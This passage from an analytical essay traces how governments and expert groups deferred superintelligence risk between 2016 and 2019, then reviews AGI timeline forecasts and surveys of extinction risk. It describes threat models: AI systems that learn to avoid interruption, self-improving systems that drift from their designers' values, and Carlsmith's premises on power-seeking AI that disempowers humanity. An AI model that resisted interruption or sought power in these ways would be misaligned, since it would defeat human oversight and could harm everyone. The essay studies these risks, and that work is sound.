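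The chapter on ethics and law does not return to Hawking's warning, though some of its evidence is relevant to it. The chapter begins with how to check that an AI system works as intended. Innovate UK, a government funding agency, had told the committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, said that traditional methods of testing software could not be extended to such systems. The committee also described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruption. This was the interruptibility research that Bostrom had recommended to the White House. The committee presented it as part of the problem of testing, alongside biased photo software, patient privacy and liability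 for driverless cars.

Some witnesses told the committee they wanted legal and ethical frameworks soon, while others feared such frameworks would do damage. The trade body techUK warned that over-regulation could stall or stifle innovation. Rob Buckingham, who had helped write a national robotics strategy, opposed "too much red tape around this at the wrong time". But a robotics manufacturer complained that standards and legal frameworks were not keeping up with the technology. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory pointed out that people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated and has robust procedures for investigating accidents.

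The committee said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions had to begin at once. This judgement was about AI regulation in general. The committee did not apply it specifically to catastrophic risk or give a separate reason for setting that subject aside.

The committee also recommended a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The Future of Humanity Institute and three allied organisations had asked for something similar, modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of test-tube babies. The new commission would draw up principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". That wording is broad enough to cover a limit on how capable AI systems could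 become, but the committee did not explain what kind of limit it had in mind.

The Future of Humanity Institute seems to have been content with the report. Its news item highlighted the passages on the institute's own research and the recommendation for a commission, and did not complain about how little attention the committee gave to superintelligence.

Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reproduces the committee's press release, in which the interim chair, Tania Mathias, repeated that it was too soon for sector-wide rules. She introduced the point by saying that AI had "some way to go" before it produced systems like those in *Star Wars*, and that for now it had narrow roles such as recognising voices or playing Go. But she also said that science fiction was slowly becoming fact, and that companies' interest in the risks did not absolve the government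 of its own responsibilities.

The documents of 2016 often mention science fiction, usually as a reason to set aside the risk of superintelligent AI. The Council mentioned it immediately after the possibility of extinction, Koenig blamed it for public fear, and Hagemann wanted to leave the matter to novelists. The people who took the risk seriously evidently expected this. Hawking and colleagues had tried to prevent the comparison two years earlier, and Good, in the passage that Price sent to the White House, had called the questions "real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside science fiction."

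The European Parliament came close to making a much stronger statement. In May 2016 its legal affairs committee circulated a draft report on civil law rules for robots, which warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people were not prepared, the draft said, this could threaten their control over their own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. The resolution Parliament adopted in February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dropped the warning about control and survival, and said that AI could possibly surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term" rather than within a few decades. The resolution is mainly about more immediate matters, such as who should pay when a robot causes damage.

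### Leaving general AI out of the definition

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. This inquiry was larger, with 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses. *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee's report, dealt with superintelligence in three paragraphs of its first chapter.

In paragraphs 14 and 15, the committee distinguished general from narrow AI in the usual way and treated machines that surpass people as general AI. In paragraph 16, it said that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI throughout the report unless stated otherwise. It gave two reasons. Narrow systems had made great progress and would probably affect people's lives most, and there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. For the second reason, it cited written evidence from the computer scientist Michael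 Wooldridge.

The committee did not need this restriction to define AI, because it had already adopted the government's definition, which covers technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. A general system would easily meet that definition, but paragraph 16 excluded it. The committee later concluded that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own field. These recommendations were about narrow AI and took no position on what to do about a general system.

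In its summary, the committee wrote more directly that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed a world without work and machines that far surpass human intelligence, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Because this judgement about priorities is in the summary, even readers who skipped the definitions would see it.

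The committee had historical reasons for caution. Its report's first chapter recounts how some experts in the 1960s had promised to solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In 1973 Sir James Lighthill's report for the Science Research Council criticised much basic AI research and doubted that general-purpose AI would be achievable in the twentieth century, if at all. An expensive British computing programme disappointed in the 1980s, and enthusiasm for AI then collapsed around the world. The White House had used Herbert Simon's chess prediction similarly. But the Lords committee added in a footnote that later research had found some accounts of the early hype exaggerated, and that many computer scientists of the period had made much more moderate forecasts.

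The organisations that warned about superintelligence did influence the Lords report, but on other subjects. The report opens with an imagined day in a life full of AI, which includes a fraudulent email that copies the writing style of the reader's partner. It took that threat from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and others. Governments found these groups useful on email fraud and safe interruption well before taking up the groups' main concern, superintelligence.

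In the United States, the legal scholar Calo (2017) dealt with the same problem of scope without changing any definitions. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists the questions that AI raises for law and government, including the use of force, privacy and the displacement of labour. Calo left the prospect that AI will "wake up and kill us" off this list and discussed it separately, writing that, if true, it would seem to "render every other policy context moot." Anyone who accepts that statement but still sets the prospect aside has to argue that it is very unlikely, or that nothing useful can be done about it yet, rather than that it is less important than privacy or jobs.

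### No agreement in Brussels

In June 2018 the European Commission instead set up an outside group, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and gave it nine months to write ethical guidelines for AI. Its 52 members were academics, company representatives and members of civil society organisations. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December.

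One section of the draft lists five critical concerns. The first four are identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, scoring citizens on their moral character, and lethal autonomous weapons. The members warned that they had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. They added a separate warning to the fifth, section 5.5, which covers "potential longer-term concerns". They wrote that it had proved "highly controversial" among them and that they could not agree on it either, and they asked the public for comments.

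The argument in section 5.5 is about expected harm. All current AI was limited to particular domains and needed skilled people to specify its targets. Over a longer horizon, however, some developments might have a very low probability and yet do very great harm. The group gave three examples:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience, could create large amounts of suffering in the machines themselves.
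- Artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgements of their own and act on them, could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- General AI could improve itself repeatedly without supervision.

In a footnote, the group explained how the last of these could go wrong. Even if the original designers had carefully built human values into the first system, nothing would guarantee that those values survived as each system designed a more powerful successor. This is the clearest explanation in any official document from these years of how a system could become misaligned without anyone intending it. It also differs from the mechanisms in the White House submissions, because here the developers give the first system the right goal, but its successors may not keep it.

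The group wrote in its draft that a risk-assessment approach "invites us" to keep these possibilities in mind and to invest resources in reducing the uncertainty about them. It compared them to "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability scientifically. Hagemann had told the White House that officials should not speak in alarming terms about a risk that had not been quantified, but the group treated the lack of a number as a reason to fund research.

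Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, later described what happened to this passage in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She reports that more than 500 commenters responded to the draft in six weeks, and that they were as divided as the experts. Her "most blatant example" of contradictory comments was whether to include general AI and artificial moral agents, and how to describe them. The group discussed this point more than any other and was still debating it in the last hour of its last meeting, in March 2019.

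Smuha reports that almost all members accepted that it was important to assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were such risks at all. According to Smuha, the dividing lines often did not follow the interests that members represented, such as those of companies, consumer groups and trade unions.

The rules made a disagreement like this hard to settle. The group had to adopt its guidelines by consensus and could vote only if consensus proved impossible. Members could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. None did, though the first page of the final document states that they did not necessarily agree with every sentence. A consensus rule favours wording that nobody objects to strongly enough to delay the rest, and the group had only nine months for the whole task.

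The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 and set seven requirements for AI, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises. The requirements include human oversight, privacy, transparency, and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. The group kept a passage on longer-term concerns at the end of the document but made it shorter and vaguer. It moved the examples to a footnote, which named general AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as examples that some people considered long-term concerns and many others believed to be unrealistic. The group also removed the explanation of how repeated self-improvement could undo a system's values, and replaced the draft's call to invest resources with a call for regular assessments.

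The European Parliament had made a similar change two years earlier. In both cases, an early draft described a specific way people might lose control, and the final text kept only a general remark about the long term. The expert group at least recorded that its members had disagreed.

### Four forms of deferral

These documents set superintelligence aside in four ways. Some placed it too far in the future, some ranked it below other problems, one defined "AI" to exclude it, and in Brussels the experts could not agree whether it was a risk. Several combined two of these. The table lists the documents' stated reasons without assessing whether they were good.

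| Document | Form of deferral | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Priority and timing | Near-term policy would be almost the same either way; work on present risks is the best preparation; general AI is at least decades away |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Timing | The field is too new for sector-wide regulation (no separate reason for leaving superintelligence aside) |
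| European Parliament resolution, February 2017 | Timing | AI might surpass human intellect only in the long term |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | Definition and priority | General AI has made little to no progress; the real risks are more mundane |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, draft, December 2018 | Lack of agreement and timing | Members disagree about how far these developments raise concerns; they seem to belong to the very distant future |
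| High-Level Expert Group, final guidelines, April 2019 | Lack of agreement | Some people consider these long-term concerns; many others find them unrealistic |

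## The reason that general AI was decades away

Nearly all the early documents set superintelligence aside at least partly because it seemed far off. President Obama made that argument most clearly in his 2016 *Wired* interview, when he said that if general AI did arrive in three to five decades, a later generation would "see it coming and figure it out." He still thought the subject worth discussing because "it stretches our imaginations", according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, and because it raises questions about choice and free will that also apply to narrow systems. But in a passage that Futurism's *Obama* reprints, he said most people were worrying about their jobs, not about a singularity (another name for an intelligence explosion).

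Obama's argument holds only if general AI is decades away, people can see it approaching, and they see it early enough to deal with it. Even a risk that is thirty years away is already urgent if preparing for it would take forty years.

### The forecast in 2016

The survey that the National Science and Technology Council cited was much less comforting than the cover letter of the Council's report, which called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

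The survey had weaknesses. Only 170 of 549 people answered, and 72 of those had attended Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Most people who go to such conferences think general AI is sensible to work on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents for an answer to find out whether they shared that view, but only three replied, which is too few to tell.

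The conference-goers did make the overall forecast earlier. Their median year for an even chance was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. But they made almost no difference to the early end of the forecast. Every group put the date for a 10 percent chance between 2020 and 2024, including the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. A sceptical official could fairly have moved the date for an even chance back by ten years and still have faced a 10 percent chance within eight years.

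Drawing a straight line between the 10 and 50 percent points puts the chance of such a machine by 2036, the end of the cover letter's 20 years, at roughly 41 percent for all respondents and 28 percent for the most-cited researchers. The Council could reply that doing "most" professions is an easier test than matching people at everything, and that superintelligence would take longer. The most-cited researchers gave only a 5 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and 50 percent within thirty. Even so, a 28 percent chance is much higher than "very unlikely" implies.

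The National Science and Technology Council had its own reason to distrust the survey. It reported in a footnote that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip, and that most of the AI predictions in a collection of 95 had put general AI within the next 20 years. These findings are equally good reason to doubt people who are sure that general AI is coming soon and people who are sure that it isn't.

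### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

At first, newer surveys supported the Council. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2016 gave a median of 2057, according to AI Impacts. Most forecasts have since moved to earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it. In one large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The 2023 survey also gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Employers take time to adopt new machines, but 69 years is a strange gap. A change of wording can also move the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the direction of the shift is more trustworthy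 than any of the dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of general AI that a panel made in April and May 2026. Under its strict definition, a commercial system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical work of every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

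In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

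| Date of forecast | Source | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Nearest equivalent | 2057 |
| 2023 | Survey in Sarma and colleagues | AI outperforms people at every task | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
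| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI does all white-collar work | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for general AI, though their medians were somewhat later. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that full automation of coding would arrive three to five years later than their previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

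Their November revision relied most on METR's investigation of Anthropic. The main figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). The benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed.

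Many people who have read METR's investigation don't expect superintelligence soon. Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed its findings, but wrote *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* after growing uneasy about what others were inferring from them. METR studied the automation of AI research. Sceptics dispute a separate claim, that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything else. A laboratory can generate data about training models much more easily than data about running a hospital. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers losing control of the future during 2027 a realistic though unlikely possibility, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50 percent.

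Other sceptics, including many within the field, doubt the current methods. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up these methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The survey is now old by the field's standards, and someone who doubts the current methods may still expect better ones soon.

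Recent forecasting records favour people with shorter timelines, though not the most optimistic of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, and experts somewhat too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Some were further off, including Elon Musk, who had predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to take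 the early part of the experts' range seriously, though it doesn't show that their 2050 forecast is wrong too, because software is one of the areas where AI improves fastest.

### If preparation takes ten years

Suppose it takes ten years to pass a law, hire and train people who can enforce it, and develop safety methods good enough to require. A government that trusts a median forecast of 2040 might then plan to start in 2030. But that plan has a 50 percent chance of being late, which would be hard to justify when the result could be a catastrophe.

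Let $F(t)$ be the chance that general AI has arrived by year $t$, $L$ the number of years that preparation takes, and $p$ the largest chance of being late that the government will accept. The latest safe year to start is

$$s = F^{-1}(p) - L$$

Here $F^{-1}(p)$ is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches $p$. For a cautious government, that year depends on the early end of the forecast, and the median may hardly matter. The table applies the formula to the survey the White House cited and to an invented forecast with the same median but much less uncertainty. It treats the median answers as a single forecast, which is only roughly right. The 25 percent column again interpolates linearly between the 10 and 50 percent points.

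| Forecast | Latest start for a 10% chance of being late | For 25% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents (10% by 2022, 50% by 2040) | 2012 | 2019 | 2030 |
| Most-cited researchers (10% by 2024, 50% by 2050) | 2014 | 2024 | 2040 |
| Invented confident forecast (10% by 2035, 50% by 2040) | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |

The first and last forecasts have the same median, but a government that will accept only a 10 percent chance of being late would have to start 13 years earlier under one than under the other. The most-cited researchers' median was ten years later than the full group's, but this gives that government only two more years before it has to start. Under either set of real answers, its starting date had already passed when the White House report came out.

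The table also provides the best numerical case for the Council's decision to wait. An official who trusted the most-cited researchers and accepted a 25 percent chance of being late could have waited until about 2024. It was therefore not absurd to wait in 2016, though it would have been absurd to wait for "decades" unless some reliable warning came first.

The same calculation leaves less time today, even with the experts' median estimate of 2050. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that general AI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a one in four chance that it would arrive by 2039. The overall chance of arrival by 2039 is therefore about 20 percent. A government that needs ten years to prepare and will accept a one in five chance of being late should start by 2029.

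The ten-year lead time is only an assumption. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, and each year cut from the lead time moves every date in the table one year later. Safety research is harder to speed up because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work.

### Whether people would see it coming

A government can safely put off preparing for general AI if it will get enough warning. In 2016 the Council had three kinds of milestone to watch for, and AI has since passed two of them and much of the third.

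Transfer learning was the first of these obstacles to be overcome. The Council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn to translate Chinese into French, or write Russian poetry, much faster. In November 2016, a month after the report, Google researchers described a network that had learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and could then translate between Japanese and Korean, a pair it had not been trained on. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt new tasks after a few examples in a prompt. Today's language models routinely translate and write poetry in all these languages.

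Methods then became more unified. In 2016, engineers generally used different designs for recognising pictures and translating text. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, now works for text, images, sound and computer code. Developers still combine it with other techniques, such as search and reinforcement learning, but one method now covers a much larger range of applications, as the Council's test required.

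AI's success at broader and less structured tasks has been mixed. A single model can now draft a contract, find a software bug and plan a series of experiments, and AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But nobody sells the housecleaning robot that the Council gave as an example, so anyone relying on that robot as a warning sign would not yet have seen it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general AI excludes physical work, so general AI could arrive under that definition before robots can clean houses.

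The Council recommended that a subcommittee monitor progress, report to senior officials and update the list of milestones. It also recommended that the government watch other countries and that companies keep officials informed. But it had attached no policy response to these milestones, so it was easy to treat each one as another impressive product. The Council had itself remarked that people stop thinking of a problem as AI once they know how to solve it.

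It also warned that if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, progress would be harder to monitor. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff to estimate Anthropic's acceleration. METR concluded that faster growth in training computing did not explain the speed-up, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence. Outsiders, including most governments, therefore cannot check that conclusion.

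Even people who follow AI closely get little warning of faster progress. Less than three months before the November revision, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one the project now infers. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar underestimate. In January she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five, and her forecast already seemed much too conservative to her. Accurate measurement had become more important by then, but the test had few tasks left that were hard for the model, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

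Mowshowitz has little sympathy for people who were surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he thinks people should have believed them sooner. That is fair, but relying on visible signs works only if people agree on what the signs mean. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. If GPT-3 was the warning, governments had about seven years if Lifland and colleagues are right, or thirty if the panel's median is right. Nobody could tell in 2020 which was right, so GPT-3 did not give governments the date that a warning was supposed to reveal.

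### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes waiting look more reasonable. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance that people could do something about, but the commission could hardly have written rules for motorways and suburbs.

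Detailed rules for general AI written in 2016 would probably have covered the wrong technology. The Council's case study for regulation was self-driving cars and drones, and standards for those would not have applied to a chatbot. Asking experts might not have helped. When Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose the kinds of research most likely to lead to human-level AI, cognitive science came first, with 48 percent. Artificial neural networks got 40 percent and large datasets 36 percent, and both are central to the systems that now worry people. A law aimed at cognitive science could have burdened harmless research for years while missing language models completely. A lawmaker who waited until 2023 knew what the leading systems were, that training them took enormous numbers of chips, and that only a few companies could afford it.

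This is a strong defence of waiting to write technical rules, but a much weaker one of waiting to build the capacity to write them. Officials who understood machine learning in 2016 could have learned about transformers in 2017, when everyone else did. Some of the safety research that Bostrom recommended to the White House, on reward hacking and on supervising systems that people can't easily check, applies directly to language models, although hardly anyone then expected such models to be dangerous.

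Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest naming in advance the events that would force a government to reconsider its assumptions. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The Council could have done the same with its milestones without guessing what kind of system would reach them. It could have proposed that companies must report a milestone and that the government must then review its policy within six months. If the milestone proved insignificant, companies would have written a few unnecessary reports and the government would have carried out an unnecessary review.

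## The reason that the risk was too speculative

Some people who wanted governments to wait in 2016 thought the evidence of risk from superintelligence was too weak to act on, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive. The White House listed it among the "longer-term speculative risks", and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center complained that nobody could quantify the risk. Two years later, the European expert group knew as little about the risk but asked for research instead of waiting.

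"Speculative" can mean that the probability is very low, that nobody knows what it is, or that nobody could estimate it even with much work. People often confuse these meanings. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Calling the risk very unlikely is an estimate, and it needs evidence as much as an estimate of 10 percent does. Someone who thinks the probability is impossible to estimate can't also call it low.

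### What AI researchers answer

The figure people quote most often, 5 percent, is a median answer that Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague, so as not to attract people with strong views. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. Most of them got a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in one of three wordings:

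| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the median in the bottom row should be no higher than the median in the top row, but it is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, so this is probably not a fluke. Psychologists have long known that people rate an outcome as more likely when the question describes a way it could happen.

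 The mean is about three times the median in the top row because a minority gave very high answers.

Context affects estimates even more than wording does. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the form of the question. Their estimates were much lower when they saw example odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their estimates may vary less. Across all three wordings, at least 41 percent of researchers still put the chance at 10 percent or more.

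Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the people who answered were more worried than the field as a whole. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found no sign of a large one, but they couldn't measure the views of people who didn't respond.

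A survey with the opposite design gives a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues heard from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, with a response rate below 8 percent. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, and only about 3 percent named existential risk. Counting every category related to existential risk, such as alignment, disempowerment and vague fears about safety, raises its share to 12 percent at most.

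O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It fairly corrects the idea that most researchers are deeply worried about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the 5 percent figure, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction can still worry more about fraud that is already happening. Opinion may also have shifted since. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower AI progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys' questions and samples differ.

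The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject began, its audience gave a median of 50 percent to nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with the arguments. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The survey can't show whether the arguments persuade people who study them or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

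Individual estimates vary even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists figures from 10 to 20 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) up to 99.99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), while Yann LeCun considers the danger much smaller than that of nuclear war. Many estimates also differ in the periods and conditions they cover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three from AI safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 percent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving gave about 50 percent with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton says that people who offer such estimates, himself included, are "just giving you their gut feeling."

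Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models Grace and colleagues' question. Because the models learned from what people write, their answers reflect the human debate and are not an independent check on it.

### Forecasters who argue with each other

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they don't trust the probabilities it produced.

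The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. Few people changed their minds, despite financial incentives.

People trained in forecasting have often beaten specialists, which is a reason to prefer the superforecasters, but their recent record on AI is poor. Todd scored forecasts and found that the superforecasters had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, and the speed of progress affects the risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*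 (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Superforecasters who underestimated progress should therefore probably raise their estimates of the risk, though nobody can say by how much.

The panel agreed much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance. Some forecasters thought such an event would frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened.

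### Carlsmith's multiplied premises

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith took a more transparent approach. He split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The premises concern highly capable systems that can make and carry out plans and that understand the effects of gaining power.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
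|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
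| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022.

This method is useful because a critic can say exactly where the estimate goes wrong. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people can contain misbehaving systems might accept the first four premises but lower the fifth from 40 percent to 1 percent, which would reduce the total to 0.13 percent. But the individual figures are still judgements, and modest errors compound. If the first five are all ten percentage points too high, the total should be 1.8 percent, and if they are all ten points too low, it should be 12 percent.

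The method can produce almost any number when given more extreme inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates an optimist's position with four premises, one at 50 percent and the other three at 1 percent each. Their product is one in two million, a hundred thousand times smaller than Carlsmith's estimate.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objects to using a single figure for each premise. If each input could be wrong by orders of magnitude, a few high values pull up the average of the product, and most of the plausible answers lie well below that average. Bates's best estimate of the risk is 1.6 percent, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3 percent. This correction is useful for judging what is most likely, but it matters less for choosing precautions, which must also account for the smaller chance that the risk is much higher.

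### The case that the numbers are useless

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic has to offer past cases, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts.

There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk, whereas insurers can predict car accidents from data on millions of similar drivers. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build such a system or lose control of it. Scientists can use physics to calculate the danger from asteroids even without a recent large impact, but they have no equivalent theory of how technology and governments develop.

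One argument is that a forecaster could have an excellent track record on elections and wars while greatly exaggerating every remote danger, and nobody would notice. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent, that one is wrong by a factor of ten thousand when the truth is one in a million. Yet on one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better, and on another about a trillion.

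They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

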